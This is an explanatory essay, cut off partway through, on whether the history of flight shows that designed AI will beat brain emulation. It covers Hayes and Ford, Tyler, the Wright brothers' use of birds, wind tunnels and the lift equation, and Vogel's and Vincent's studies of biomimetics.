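# Birds, airplanes and artificial intelligence: does the history of flight show that designing a mind beats copying one?

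## What is the argument from birds and airplanes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people and animals. Researchers have long disagreed over how closely such a machine has to resemble a brain, and one familiar argument draws on the history of flight. For centuries, inventors tried to imitate birds with flapping wings, but the machines that eventually succeeded had fixed wings and propellers. Many people infer from this that engineers will probably achieve machine intelligence without copying the brain.

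How much the comparison with flight proves depends on what "copying" means, and people who use the comparison mean different things by the word. A wing with a curve copied from a pigeon owes something to birds, but much less than a bone-by-bone replica of a pigeon does. Proposals for building AI also vary in how much they copy from natural minds.

### Three routes to machine intelligence

The most literal copy would be a whole brain emulation, a computer model built by scanning one particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. According to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, some people see this as the easy route because it seems to require only much faster processors and much finer scans, with no new ideas about thinking.

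Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, takes working principles from the brain without copying any individual brain. *Biological Engineering* (2025), a paper on what engineers have learned from living things, gives the example of neural networks. These are programs made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted by training on data. Traditionally, the units represent the bodies of nerve cells and little else about them. Adding more features of real nerve cells lets such a network solve a problem with less computation.

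Designed AI, which some of the literature calls de novo AI, is AI whose workings do not come from the brain. One example is a chess program that wins by searching through millions of positions, a method that did not come from studying neurons. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made nearly the same distinction, between AI that takes inspiration from human cognition and AI that avoids it. They called avoidance "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach", but their paper focuses on AI inspired by human cognition. People disagree about which category today's neural networks belong to.

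### Predicting from past cases

Anyone who reasons from airplanes to AI is using a reference class, a group of past cases used to predict how a new case will turn out. For example, a family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can study the builder's plan or ask how long the last twenty kitchens took. The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. If fifteen of the twenty kitchens ran late, the base rate of delay is 75 percent, and the family should start from that figure however good the plan looks.

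For AI, the relevant past cases are abilities that living creatures had before machines did, and the relevant rate is how often engineers succeeded by copying the creature. Flight is the case most people remember.

### How writers on AI have used the comparison

The comparison goes back at least to the 1960s. Maurice Wilkes (1967), in his Turing Award lecture *Computers Then and Now*, used flapping-wing machines as a warning to engineers. A decade later, an article in Creative Computing (1977), a magazine for computer hobbyists, reworked older material from the AI literature around a remark by Leonardo da Vinci. Its author granted that people had wasted a good deal of effort on machines that flapped, and emphasized understanding the natural laws that govern a bird's flight. In this version of the argument, engineers should still study birds but shouldn't copy their flapping.

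A much fuller version came in 1995, in Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, which attacked the idea that AI should aim to pass the Turing test. In the test as people usually describe it, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Hayes and Ford thought this was a badly designed experiment. It tests for the absence of a difference, and a judge who finds none may not have asked good enough questions. It also cannot measure partial progress, because a player who gives himself away in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. They also thought the test rewards the wrong skills, because a machine has to hide any talent that people lack. One program that won the Loebner competition, a contest similar to Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at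 human typing speed.

Hayes and Ford's deeper complaint was that a machine that passed for a person would be of little use. There are plenty of people already, they argued, and many of the most useful computer programs are valuable because they are unlike people. A program with a natural mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities would need a disguise to pass for a person, which they compared to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". A few hundred years ago, they argued, people could have defined artificial flight as making a machine that flies like a bird, because birds were the only example they had. Progress came when engineers dropped that definition and set functional goals such as lift and stability, which they could pursue one at a time. The resulting airplanes could not land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, and Hayes and Ford doubted that any airplane ever would.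 They did not consider this a failure, and thought the same of an AI that never learns to converse quite as people do.

All of this concerns what AI should aim at and leaves open how to get there. Someone could copy a brain to build a tool that doesn't talk like a person, or produce human-sounding conversation by methods that have little to do with neurons. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, come close to doing the latter. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described them as "imperfect replicas" distilled from humanity's documents, and contrasted their training with the evolution that shaped animal brains. He thought it possible that they would eventually be to animals what planes are to birds. Because the goal and the method are separate questions, Hayes and Ford's case against imitation as a goal gives no reason, by itself, to expect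 that brain emulation would fail or come late.

The best-known statement of the comparison is a sentence in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard introduction to the field. They wrote that people achieved artificial flight once the Wright brothers, among others, had "stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics". Lake and colleagues quote the sentence from the 2003 edition. Russell and Norvig use it to explain why AI researchers have put little effort into the Turing test, and they add that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that could fool a pigeon. In context, then, it is part of another argument about goals. Read by itself, though, it is a causal claim about history, that inventors succeeded because they stopped imitating birds. People who repeat it are usually making a point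 about method, and whether the Wrights owed so little to birds is a factual question.

Tim Tyler's *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an undated essay and video script, used the comparison explicitly against emulation. Tyler argued against the view that engineers will be able to scan a person's brain and run it on a computer before any other route to machine intelligence works. Some of his reasons were economic. He thought the organisations best placed to pay for AI want something enormous with superhuman abilities, whereas a scanned brain gives them one human-sized mind that needs a body. He also judged the brain unmaintainable as a piece of engineering, like most products of mutation and natural selection.

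In the essay, Tyler treated flight as one instance of a wider pattern. He wrote that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning and copying birds. They learned from nature that flight was possible and took some inspiration from it, but the details came from elsewhere. Similarly, nobody invented the water filter by scanning a kidney or designed the Hoover Dam by scanning beaver dams. Solar panels have little in common with leaves, people dig tunnels differently from moles, and submarines don't closely resemble fish. Given this pattern, he concluded, it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out to be much like human intelligence.

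If flight is the only case, the reference class has one member, so the base rate can only be zero or 100 percent. Adding the filters, dams, panels, tunnels and submarines brings the class to six. That is still few, but enough to suggest a regularity that flight could not establish by itself.

### The argument step by step

Put together from these versions, and aimed at emulation as Tyler aimed it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

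1. When engineers have matched something that living things do, they have seldom done it by copying the living thing.
2. Intelligence is a capability of the same kind.
3. So designed AI will probably come before whole brain emulation, and will probably perform better.

The claim about engineers is historical, so in principle one can settle it by listing cases and counting, though someone has to decide which cases to include and how close a resemblance counts as a copy. Tyler picked his examples to make a point, and some of them are odd evidence about copying, because it is hard to think of an engineer who tried to copy a beaver dam by scanning it and failed. Copies that people attempted and abandoned would be stronger evidence than copies nobody wanted.

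Grouping intelligence with flight is a judgement of similarity, which counting cases cannot settle. Hayes and Ford defended the grouping by arguing that computation is to thought what aerodynamics is to flight, a theory that applies equally well to the natural and the artificial kind. On their view, psychology resembles the study of natural flight, AI resembles aeronautical engineering, and computer science supplies the theory that both use. If they are right, an engineer can learn the theory and ignore the biological details. Someone who doubts that thought has such a general theory, or that anyone has found it yet, will want to put intelligence in a different class, perhaps with inventions whose makers had to stay close to the original.

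The step from the premises to the conclusion is only probable, even for a reader who accepts both premises. A base rate describes what usually happened, and the next case may be one of the exceptions. Doubts about similarity weaken the forecast further, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *b* be the base rate at which engineers got there without copying, *s* the probability that intelligence belongs in the same class, and *r* the chance one would give designed AI of coming first if it does not belong there. The overall chance that designed AI comes first is then

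*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

With invented figures of 90 percent for *b*, 60 percent for *s* and 50 percent for *r*, the result is 0.54 + 0.20, or 74 percent. If *s* drops to 30 percent, the result falls to 62 percent, even though the historical record has not changed. With *s* back at 60 percent, even a perfect record of success without copying would raise the forecast only from 74 to 80 percent. Much of the disagreement over the comparison is, in effect, about *s*.

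The conclusion also has a gap, because how engineers first reached a capability is evidence about what will come first, but not, by itself, about which of two machines will be better once both exist.

### Unnecessary, slower or worse

People who bring up the airplane may have any of three conclusions in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The most modest version of the argument is that copying is unnecessary. A single working airplane proves this for flight, however long it took to build and however badly it flew. For AI, this means nobody can dismiss a program merely because it is unlike a brain. This version of the argument doesn't show whether designing a mind is quicker than copying one.

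The claim that copying is *slower* is about how inventors spent their time. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* calls birds "terrible models for human flight" and says that paying too much attention to them, often unconsciously, has repeatedly held back aircraft design. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) quotes a museum scientist, Carrano, who thought that what birds do is so sophisticated that working backwards from it would have been daunting 100 or 150 years ago. Tyler similarly forecast that duplicating a brain in another medium would take so much effort that other kinds of machine intelligence would arrive well before anyone finished.

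But the forecast depends on why inventors learned so slowly from birds. If they lost decades because they could not work out how a wing worked, a method of copying that doesn't require such understanding might avoid the delay. Supporters of emulation, including the economist Robin Hanson, say that scanning is such a method, and part of Tyler's essay is a reply to him.

The argument also concludes that the copy would be worse. Tyler called the human brain "an extremely poor quality component", and Hayes and Ford thought that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. The history of flight gives this conclusion mixed support, because which design is better depends on the task. Airplanes have flown at three times the speed of sound, but fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre poorly compared with animals. For at least some tasks, an imitation of the animal now has the advantage.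 *Biological Engineering* credits small flapping-wing machines with superior precision and energy efficiency.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for closer ties between AI and neuroscience, turns this into an objection to the comparison. It argues that aeronautical engineers are not trying to achieve bird-level flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. Engineers who did want a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds very closely. Hayes and Ford used almost the same example to support the opposite advice. They could answer that AI should not aim for human-level intelligence. The objection has little force for readers who agree with them, but a good deal for anyone who wants a machine to cope with an unpredictable world as well as an animal does.

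Dileep George (2017) joked in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* that a flight researcher who takes no inspiration from birds writes down an objective function for flight (a numerical score to maximise) and ends up building a catapult, which does get things into the air. He worried that a machine could score well on a measure of intelligence and still lack much of what makes natural intelligence worth having. He urged researchers who want human-like intelligence to consider how it differs from the successes of neural networks. To conclude that copying gives a worse machine, we therefore have to say what the machine is for, and we can't learn that from the airplane.

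### What the argument leaves standing

Tyler argued only against the view that emulation will come first, which he called extreme. He had little quarrel with using the brain for clues, which he described as "a much more moderate and defensible position". This narrow target suits his evidence, because his examples rule out only a scan or a close resemblance, and he allowed that the aviators took inspiration from nature. Hayes and Ford similarly noted that aeronautical engineers still look to birds for ideas. Karpathy, in the post where he compared planes with birds, still thought animals worth learning from. He was warier in an interview the same month, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. He said he was very hesitant to take inspiration from brains because they came from a very different process, which AI developers are not running.

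People tend to drop these limits in everyday use. George reports that people often offer the airplane as a reason for not looking to biology at all, and *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* treats "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes" as the usual refrain. Tyler's list does not support that conclusion, because engineers who seldom built replicas may still have taken useful hints from biology.

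The argument would count against brain-inspired AI only with a much stronger historical premise, that engineers who took *ideas* from living things usually did worse than those who took none. Wilkes came close to asserting this in his 1967 lecture. In a passage reproduced by AZ Quotes, he said that animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles, and that engineers who sought inspiration in animals "have usually been misled". But he was discussing automatic assembly devices, and his only example was early flapping machines.

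A serious defence of the stronger premise would need many cases, each comparing people who studied the animal with people who attacked the same problem without doing so, since most attempts at a hard invention fail whatever their inspiration. It would also need a reason to think that hints from the brain in particular mislead. Two candidates are the difference in materials that Wilkes mentioned and the difference in origins that troubled Karpathy, but neither shows that a given hint will fail. Lake and colleagues held that reverse engineering human intelligence had already informed AI, and the nerve-cell features that make neural networks more efficient to run are a small example that supports them.

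The stronger premise would also have to hold for flight itself, and accounts of its history conflict. Hayes and Ford maintained that experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, by working with artificial flyers rather than from nature, and that only then could people recognise it in a gull's wing. But *Biological Engineering* traces the importance of a curved wing section to Leonardo's study of birds in 1505, and Smithsonian Magazine credits gliding birds with inspiring the curved, stationary wings of early gliders. If the curve did come from birds, the airplane is a successful example of biological inspiration.

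## How much did the inventors of flight take from birds?

An inventor can copy some features of a bird and ignore others. Birds have curved wings, they flap, they get their support from air moving past a surface, and they have ways of keeping their balance in a gust. The people who worked on flight before 1903 chose very different features to copy, which is partly why historians can disagree about whether the same airplane imitates a bird.

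### Flapping, and the trouble with size

The earliest experimenters copied the flapping of birds' wings. NASA's *The Wind and Beyond* (2023), a documentary history of aerodynamics, describes men in the Middle Ages who put on wings of wood, feathers and cloth and jumped to their deaths from cathedral towers. Leonardo da Vinci's ornithopter was also designed to flap its wings. NASA's historians think people had the materials for something like a modern hang glider thousands of years ago, and they count the belief that humans must imitate birds among the major reasons nobody flew. A hang glider also imitates a bird, but one that is gliding rather than flapping. The historians trace the belief to poor observation, since people could see wings flap with the naked eye but not how they produced lift.

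Human arms are a bad place to attach wings. In his 1809 essay *On Aerial Navigation*, the English baronet Sir George Cayley estimated that a bird's chest muscles hold more than two-thirds of its strength, while the muscles a man could use to flap wings on his arms make up perhaps a tenth of his mass.

Flying also gets harder with size, as Wilbur and Orville Wright found as boys. In an account reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* (2008), they recalled a toy helicopter of cork, bamboo and paper that their father brought home in 1878. They built copies of it, and the larger the copy, the worse it flew. They wrote that they had not known at the time that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power.

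Their figure is a little low for an exact scale copy. If every dimension doubles, the wing area goes up four times and the weight eight times, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast. The power it needs is proportional to weight times speed, so it goes up about 11 times (8 × 1.4), while muscle grows only eightfold. A flapping man is therefore worse off than a pigeon even if his chest muscles make up the same share of his weight. Copying the pigeon more carefully would not have helped him, but an engine could have, if it gave more power for its weight than muscle does.

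Cayley saw the need for such an engine, but he did not rule out human flapping. He was encouraged by a report that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had risen into the air by working a pair of wings. According to an editor's note to the reprinted essay, a balloon was carrying most of Degen's weight.

### Cayley holds the wing still

A bird's wing stroke both holds the bird up and drives it forward. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, inventors before Cayley assumed that a machine's propulsion also had to do both. Cayley separated the two jobs, and by 1799, as the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley* recounts, he understood that lift has to balance weight while thrust overcomes drag, the air's resistance to forward motion. A fixed wing can then supply the lift while another part of the machine supplies the thrust.

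Cayley's explanation in *On Aerial Navigation* starts with large birds, which at full speed can hold their wings out without flapping and skim along level for some time. He drew the wing as a slanted line in a horizontal current of air and took the force on it as perpendicular to the wing. He split that force into a vertical part, which equals the bird's weight, and a horizontal part, which gradually slows the bird down. If something else supplies a forward push equal to the horizontal part, the bird can go on indefinitely without moving its wings. Cayley concluded that the whole problem was to "make a surface support a given weight" by applying power to the resistance of the air.

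He based his figures for this on a rook, which weighs about one pound for each square foot of wing and which he estimated flew at about 34.5 feet per second. So he proposed 200 square feet of cloth to carry a man and machine weighing 200 pounds. He calculated that with the cloth at an angle of six degrees, and ignoring the resistance of the man and the frame, a steady pull of about 21 pounds would keep the machine in the air at 35 feet per second.

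Cayley also used birds as evidence about wing curvature. The rook he studied got more support from its wings than experiments on flat surfaces could explain, and he suggested that the hollow underside made the difference. This is hard to reconcile with Hayes and Ford's view that the airfoil did not come from nature. Cayley, who described the glider he built as a "noble white bird", gave up flapping as a source of lift but not entirely as a source of thrust, since he still imagined driving the machine by beating surfaces against the air.

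### Lilienthal's gliders and Ader's bat

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made the most systematic attempt to build on what birds do. He studied storks and measured the forces on flat and curved surfaces mounted on a rotating arm. In 1889 he published the results in a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation, and from 1891 he flew gliders with curved, ribbed wings.

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, Wilbur Wright credited Otto Lilienthal with discovering that air pushes on a curved surface in a more useful direction than on a flat one. The force on a flat plate is perpendicular to the surface, so tilting the plate always turns part of the force into drag. On a curved surface the force can lean forward of the perpendicular, which gives more lift and less drag. Wright's measurements confirmed the effect, although his numbers differed.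 He also thought that Lilienthal's roughly two thousand glides, a few longer than 1,000 feet, were probably the greatest contribution any one man had made to the problem of flight.

Lilienthal's weak point was balance. He hung from the glider and swung his body to keep his weight under the point where the lift acted. The Wrights thought this method would not work for large machines, because a man has limited weight and can move it only a limited distance, while the disturbing forces grow with the size of the wing and the strength of the wind. Lilienthal died after a crash in August 1896.

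Lilienthal balanced his gliders by shifting his weight. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to an American engineer who also built gliders, Wilbur wrote that birds have "more positive and energetic methods" of recovering their balance than shifting their weight. Lilienthal had not copied birds' method of control, which turned out to matter a great deal. He still hoped to copy their flapping, and he built machines in which a small motor would beat the wing tips, but flapping turned out to be unnecessary.

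Clément Ader, a French engineer, modelled his flying machines on the bat. They had folding wings of fabric stretched over long ribs like a bat's fingers, but the wings did not flap, and steam engines drove propellers instead. The first, the Éole, hopped about 50 metres in 1890, barely clear of the ground. A successor, the Avion, failed its trials for the French army in 1897, and Wright and Wright mention Ader's work only as a government-funded failure. Ader had no effective way to balance the machine in the air, so it would have failed with wings of any shape, and its failure does not show that the bat was a poor model.

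### The Wrights, a buzzard and a paper tube

The Wrights, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, took notice of flight when Lilienthal died, and a book on ornithology revived their interest in 1899. The Smithsonian curator Tom Crouch reconstructs these beginnings in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, mostly from testimony the brothers gave years later in patent suits. In a deposition quoted in the Smithsonian Institution's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur recalled that people then used human flight as a standard example of the impossible. The brothers reasoned that thousands of creatures with very different bodies, including insects, fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals, traveled through the air, so a person might too.

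This argument relies on nature but gives no reason to copy any one animal. If bats and beetles both fly, flight cannot depend on details they do not share. Orville Wright remembered his and Wilbur's thinking as drawing more directly on birds. In a passage that introduces his *How We Made The First Flight*, he said they could see nothing in a bird's means of flight that "could not be built on a larger scale and used by man".

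The Wright brothers decided that wings and engines were nearly good enough and that balance was the real problem. They planned to set the left and right wings at different angles to the wind. The wing at the larger angle gets more lift and rises, so the pilot can raise whichever side has dropped. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Orville first suggested mounting the wings on geared shafts, which Wilbur thought too heavy. One evening in July, Wilbur noticed that he could twist a small square paper tube by pushing one end of the top face forward and the other end back. If the top and bottom faces were the wings of a biplane, the same movement would tilt one pair of wing tips up and the other pair down. The brothers called this wing warping, and Wilbur built a kite with a five-foot span to test it. The kite responded well to its cords, though it sometimes dived very fast.

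Ten months later, in his May 1900 letter to Chanute, Wilbur wrote that a buzzard tipped over by a gust rights itself by twisting its wing tips in opposite directions. He said his own machine would use this "torsion principle".

Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, treats this as the simplest answer the Wrights gave about where warping came from. He also reports that Orville later said nearly the opposite, that he could think of nothing original they had learned by watching birds. Orville compared it to learning magic from a magician, because people who already know the trick notice things they had missed.

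These statements can be reconciled. Wilbur's letter, written after the paper tube and the kite, shows that he believed buzzards warp their wings, but he did not quite say that he got the idea from them. Having just built a twisting kite, he would have known what to look for in a buzzard, as Orville's remark implies. But Wilbur was also watching birds before he built the kite. When he wrote to the Smithsonian for books in May 1899, he said that his observations had convinced him that human flight was practicable, and he had already read a book on animal movement by the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey several times. Callander points out that Marey's work and the pamphlets the Smithsonian sent back described how birds use their wings.

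The patent suits may also have influenced the brothers' memories. Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, argued that warping was an old principle that the Wrights had not discovered, so they had a reason to stress what they had worked out for themselves. The evidence doesn't support naming a single origin with confidence, but birds probably helped persuade Wilbur that changing the wings was the right way to balance, and he learned from the tube how to build such wings.

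The brothers kept watching birds at Kitty Hawk, the windy stretch of North Carolina coast where they tested their gliders. In a second letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur estimated that a hundred buzzards, eagles, ospreys and hawks lived within half a mile of the camp, and wrote that observing them had settled several disputed points. In May he had thought that birds balance partly by drawing in one wing, but in September he wrote in his notebook, *Observations on Soaring* (1900), that they did not seem to draw in one more than the other. He also noticed that when a gust pushes a buzzard's nose up, the bird drops its wings far below its body to bring the nose down again. The Wrights did not copy this, and instead controlled the nose with a movable horizontal surface in front of the wings, where no bird has one.

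The Wrights left the pilot to balance the machine, much as a bird balances itself. Most earlier designers had set their wings in a shallow V, which tends to roll a machine level in calm air but lets gusts upset it. The Wrights built a machine with no tendency to right itself. Wilbur Wright told engineers that birds balance so skilfully that people appreciate the skill only when they try to imitate it. He thought watching birds could teach only so much, and that anyone who wanted to learn had to get on the machine rather than "sit on a fence and watch the birds" in perfect safety.

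In free flight in 1901, the wing at the larger angle sometimes sank when it should have risen, a problem that watching buzzards had not prepared the Wrights for. Wright and Wright explain that the larger angle also increased the drag on that wing, which slowed it until it lost more lift than it had gained. They corrected this with a movable upright tail rudder, which birds lack, and worked it together with the wing warping.

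So the airplane only partly supports the historical premise. Tyler's claim that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning and copying birds holds. But the fixed, curved wing drew partly on gliding birds, and the control system probably drew partly on buzzards. NASA's historians, who blame the imitation of birds for centuries of failure, also write that the Wrights controlled their machine by deflecting its surfaces "as Wilbur had seen birds do". Russell and Norvig's sentence is therefore misleading if it means that the Wrights had stopped looking at birds, though its claim about wind tunnels holds up better.

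### The lift equation and an inherited error

The Wrights' first two gliders lifted far less than they had calculated. They had used the standard equation of the time:

L = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the wing area in square feet and *V* is the airspeed in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, named after the engineer John Smeaton, is the force in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it. The lift coefficient, *C*, is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

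The glider of 1901 had 308 square feet of wing. For an angle of three degrees, Lilienthal's table gave a *C* of 0.545, and the usual value of *k* was 0.005. In a wind of 17 miles per hour the equation then gives

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds,

which is just enough for the 240 pounds of machine and pilot. In fact, as Wilbur Wright reported, such a wind would not hold up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds, at that angle. He put the real lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

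He suspected several errors. The wind gauge seemed to read nearly 15 percent high, *k* was probably at least 20 percent too large, and Lilienthal's figure for *C* was nearly 50 percent higher than the brothers' own early tests gave. Stacking one wing above the other also reduced the lift somewhat. If we correct the windspeed and *C* by the amounts he named, and use the brothers' later value of *k*, about 0.0033, the calculated lift falls to 81 pounds, a third of the original figure. These corrections therefore account for the shortfall fairly well.

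The old value of *k* stayed in use for a long time, although anyone with a plate and a rotating arm could check it. Smeaton found that a square foot of surface met a resistance of one pound at 21 feet per second, which gives a *k* of about 0.0049. Cayley repeated the experiment and got 23.6 feet per second, which gives 0.0039. By the Wrights' day, published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA's page on their lift equation. Lilienthal used 0.005, and the Wrights took it from him. The modern value is 0.00326.

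Errors in *C* were harder to find, because any change to the wing changes *C*. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel, with a balance that compared the lift of a small model wing with the drag of a flat plate. Both were in the same wind, so the brothers could find *C* without knowing *k* or the exact windspeed. They tabulated results for nearly 50 surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees.

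Some results looked wrong. For example, the pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to everyone else's measurements. Wright and Wright tested this with a weather vane that had two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If their figure was right, any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round, so the vane could not point steadily into the wind. In the test, the vane behaved as their figure implied.

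The tunnel tests also showed that Lilienthal had been partly right. NASA explains that his figures were correct for his own wings, which were fairly short and had an elliptical outline, but did not apply to the long, narrow rectangular wings that the Wrights were building. Nobody could have learned this by watching a buzzard, because a buzzard never changes the outline of its wing while keeping everything else the same. The Shapell manuscript collection describes a letter in which Orville credited "laboratory work" with making the brothers' first powered machine possible.

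That machine, the 1903 Flyer, shows what the corrected numbers were worth. The Smithsonian Institution reproduces a description that gives it 510 square feet of wing. Its longest flight on December 17 covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds, or about 10 miles per hour, against a wind of about 20, so its airspeed was close to 30. With a *C* of 0.5, the equation gives

0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds.

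Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had allowed for a weight of 750 or 800 pounds with the pilot aboard, and NASA lists 3,352 newtons, or about 754 pounds. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a pilot changes *C* by changing the wing's angle, and the Flyer needed a *C* of roughly 0.5 to stay up.

With the old *k* of 0.005, the same calculation gives 1,148 pounds, about 50 percent more. A designer who trusted that value would have thought 337 square feet of wing was enough. At 30 miles per hour, that wing would have lifted only 500 pounds, and the machine would have had to reach 37 miles per hour to take off.

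Cayley's rook would have given this designer a better estimate than the accepted constant. The rook carried one pound per square foot of wing at 34.5 feet per second, which scales up to about 1.6 pounds per square foot at 30 miles per hour. The Flyer carried about 1.5. The match is partly luck, because a rook and the Flyer don't necessarily meet the air at equivalent angles. Still, a bird in flight provides a kind of measurement that doesn't depend on *k*, so the error in *k* doesn't affect it.

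### Flying before the theory

The lift equation describes how lift varies with speed and area but not why a wing lifts, and the Wrights had to find the coefficient *C* by experiment. The oldest theory treated air as a stream of separate particles and took the force on a surface to be proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At six degrees, the predicted force is about 1 percent of the force on a plate facing the wind. Cayley dismissed the rule as useless because the French Academy had measured 40 percent in its experiments.

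Nineteenth-century mathematicians had much better equations for moving fluids, including fluids with friction, but they could not solve them for a wing. After their 1901 trials, the Wrights concluded that the calculations behind every flying machine were unreliable and that "all were simply groping in the dark".

The Wright brothers had to work out their own theory of propellers. They had expected to borrow one from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. So the brothers treated a propeller blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, argued about it for months, and designed their propellers from their wind-tunnel tables. The first pair turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than the earlier experimenters Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley had achieved.

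The mathematical theory of lift was just beginning to appear, and it played no part in the Flyer. In 1902 the German mathematician Martin Kutta, who knew of Lilienthal's results with curved wings, calculated the lift on a thin curved plate. In 1906 the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski published the general rule that the lift on each foot of wingspan equals the density of the air times the airspeed times the circulation. Circulation measures how strongly the air flows around the wing, in addition to flowing past it. When a wing produces lift this way, air moves faster above it than below. Air must leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, and this condition determines the amount of circulation. Engineers could then calculate a lift coefficient that the Wrights had to measure.

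Hayes and Ford's comparison of computation with aerodynamics fits later aviation better than it fits the first airplane. To build and fly that airplane, the Wright brothers relied on tables of measurements, their own theory of propellers and extensive practice in gliders.

Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, supplied much of the missing theory. In 1904 he showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, which helped explain both drag and the sudden loss of lift when a wing tilts too far. At the end of the First World War he published a method for calculating how a wing's span affects its lift and drag. The method explained why long, narrow wings perform differently from short ones, a difference the Wrights had found in tests of model wings in 1901.

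## How often have engineers succeeded by copying nature?

The airplane is a mixed case, because its builders took the curved wing partly from birds and most of their numbers from a wind tunnel. Estimating how often copying nature succeeds requires many more cases. The American biophysicist Otto Schmitt coined the term "biomimetics" in the 1950s for engineering that deliberately takes a solution from a living thing. Its supporters have compiled long lists of successes, and sceptics have lists of their own. Two researchers, Steven Vogel and Julian Vincent, tried to examine the record more systematically.

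### Vogel's short list of real copies

Steven Vogel, a biologist at Duke University, studied how animals and plants cope with physical forces. In *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (2000; first published in 1998), he asks why people and living things build so differently when they share the same gravity, air and water. For example, people often use right angles and wheels, which are rare in organisms.

Vogel's answer is partly about size. In a passage quoted by American Scientist (1998), he wrote that the two technologies must differ "simply because the two span different size scales". Most organisms are much smaller than most machines, and a force that hardly matters at one size can dominate at another. Manufacturing also differs, since a factory usually makes things smaller than itself, while cells build bodies far larger than a cell.

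Natural selection also works under handicaps that engineers don't share, several of which Vogel listed in a 2003 article for materials scientists. Selection has no foresight, it can rarely move a good device from one lineage to another, and it can only make small changes to what already exists. So a biological design may be only the best that could evolve from an animal's ancestors. He pointed out that no known organism uses metal as a material, although every cell can handle metal atoms. Nor does any organism weave cloth, float in the air like a balloon, or run on a heat engine, which can have a better power-to-weight ratio than muscle.

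Many human devices look like natural ones, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that engineers copied nature. Vogel's *Rhino horns and paper cups* (2000) gives three possible explanations for a resemblance. The engineer may have copied the organism, or the same physical problem may have led to the same design in both, as with hollow columns and hollow bones. The likeness may also be a coincidence, and his main example of this is the cone. People make paper cups conical so that they stack inside each other, while a rhinoceros horn is conical because a cone can grow by adding material at one end without changing its shape.

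Vogel thought that most resemblances between nature and technology come from shared physics, and few from copying. He accepted decent evidence of copying for barbed wire, streamlined bodies, earphones and rayon, and found the diversity of such cases more impressive than their number. Close imitation, he wrote in 2003, "has had no glorious history". He gave spider silk as an example of how admirers of nature go wrong. Silk absorbs about five times as much energy per kilogram as Kevlar before it breaks, but it is only a twentieth as stiff as steel and returns just 35 percent of the energy used to stretch it. That suits a web, which has to stop a fly without flinging it out again. Vogel also warned against using silk for parachute cord, as reported in Discover (1998), because silk heats up as it stretches and a thick cord could not shed the heat as a thin strand does.

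Vogel still wanted engineers to study organisms. He thought nature's technology was a good source of ideas because it was so unlike ours. For example, he suggested that someone who wants the properties of silk might design a "pseudosilk" that factories can make efficiently, instead of synthesising the spider's protein.

So Vogel's evidence supports Tyler's view that engineers seldom copy closely, though it doesn't give a percentage. An important limit here is that his book covers mechanical devices, not brains. The reviewer for American Scientist noted that it leaves out biological chemistry, and called the technology of biological computation "largely unexplored and poorly understood".

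### Vincent's 12 percent

Julian Vincent, then director of a biomimetics centre at the University of Bath, produced a percentage. He and his colleagues started from TRIZ, a Russian system for solving engineering problems. Its founder, Genrich Altshuller, treated each invention as the resolution of a conflict, such as wanting a part to be stronger when that would make it heavier. Altshuller and his helpers worked through about 3 million patents and reduced the solutions to 40 "inventive principles".

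Vincent explains in *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?* that his group had less time and fewer people, so they reduced the scheme to six things a solution can change: substance, structure, energy, space, time and information. They then compared how engineers and organisms resolve the same types of conflict. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, a later paper that builds on the work, the biological side of the comparison drew on 500 phenomena and 270 functions.

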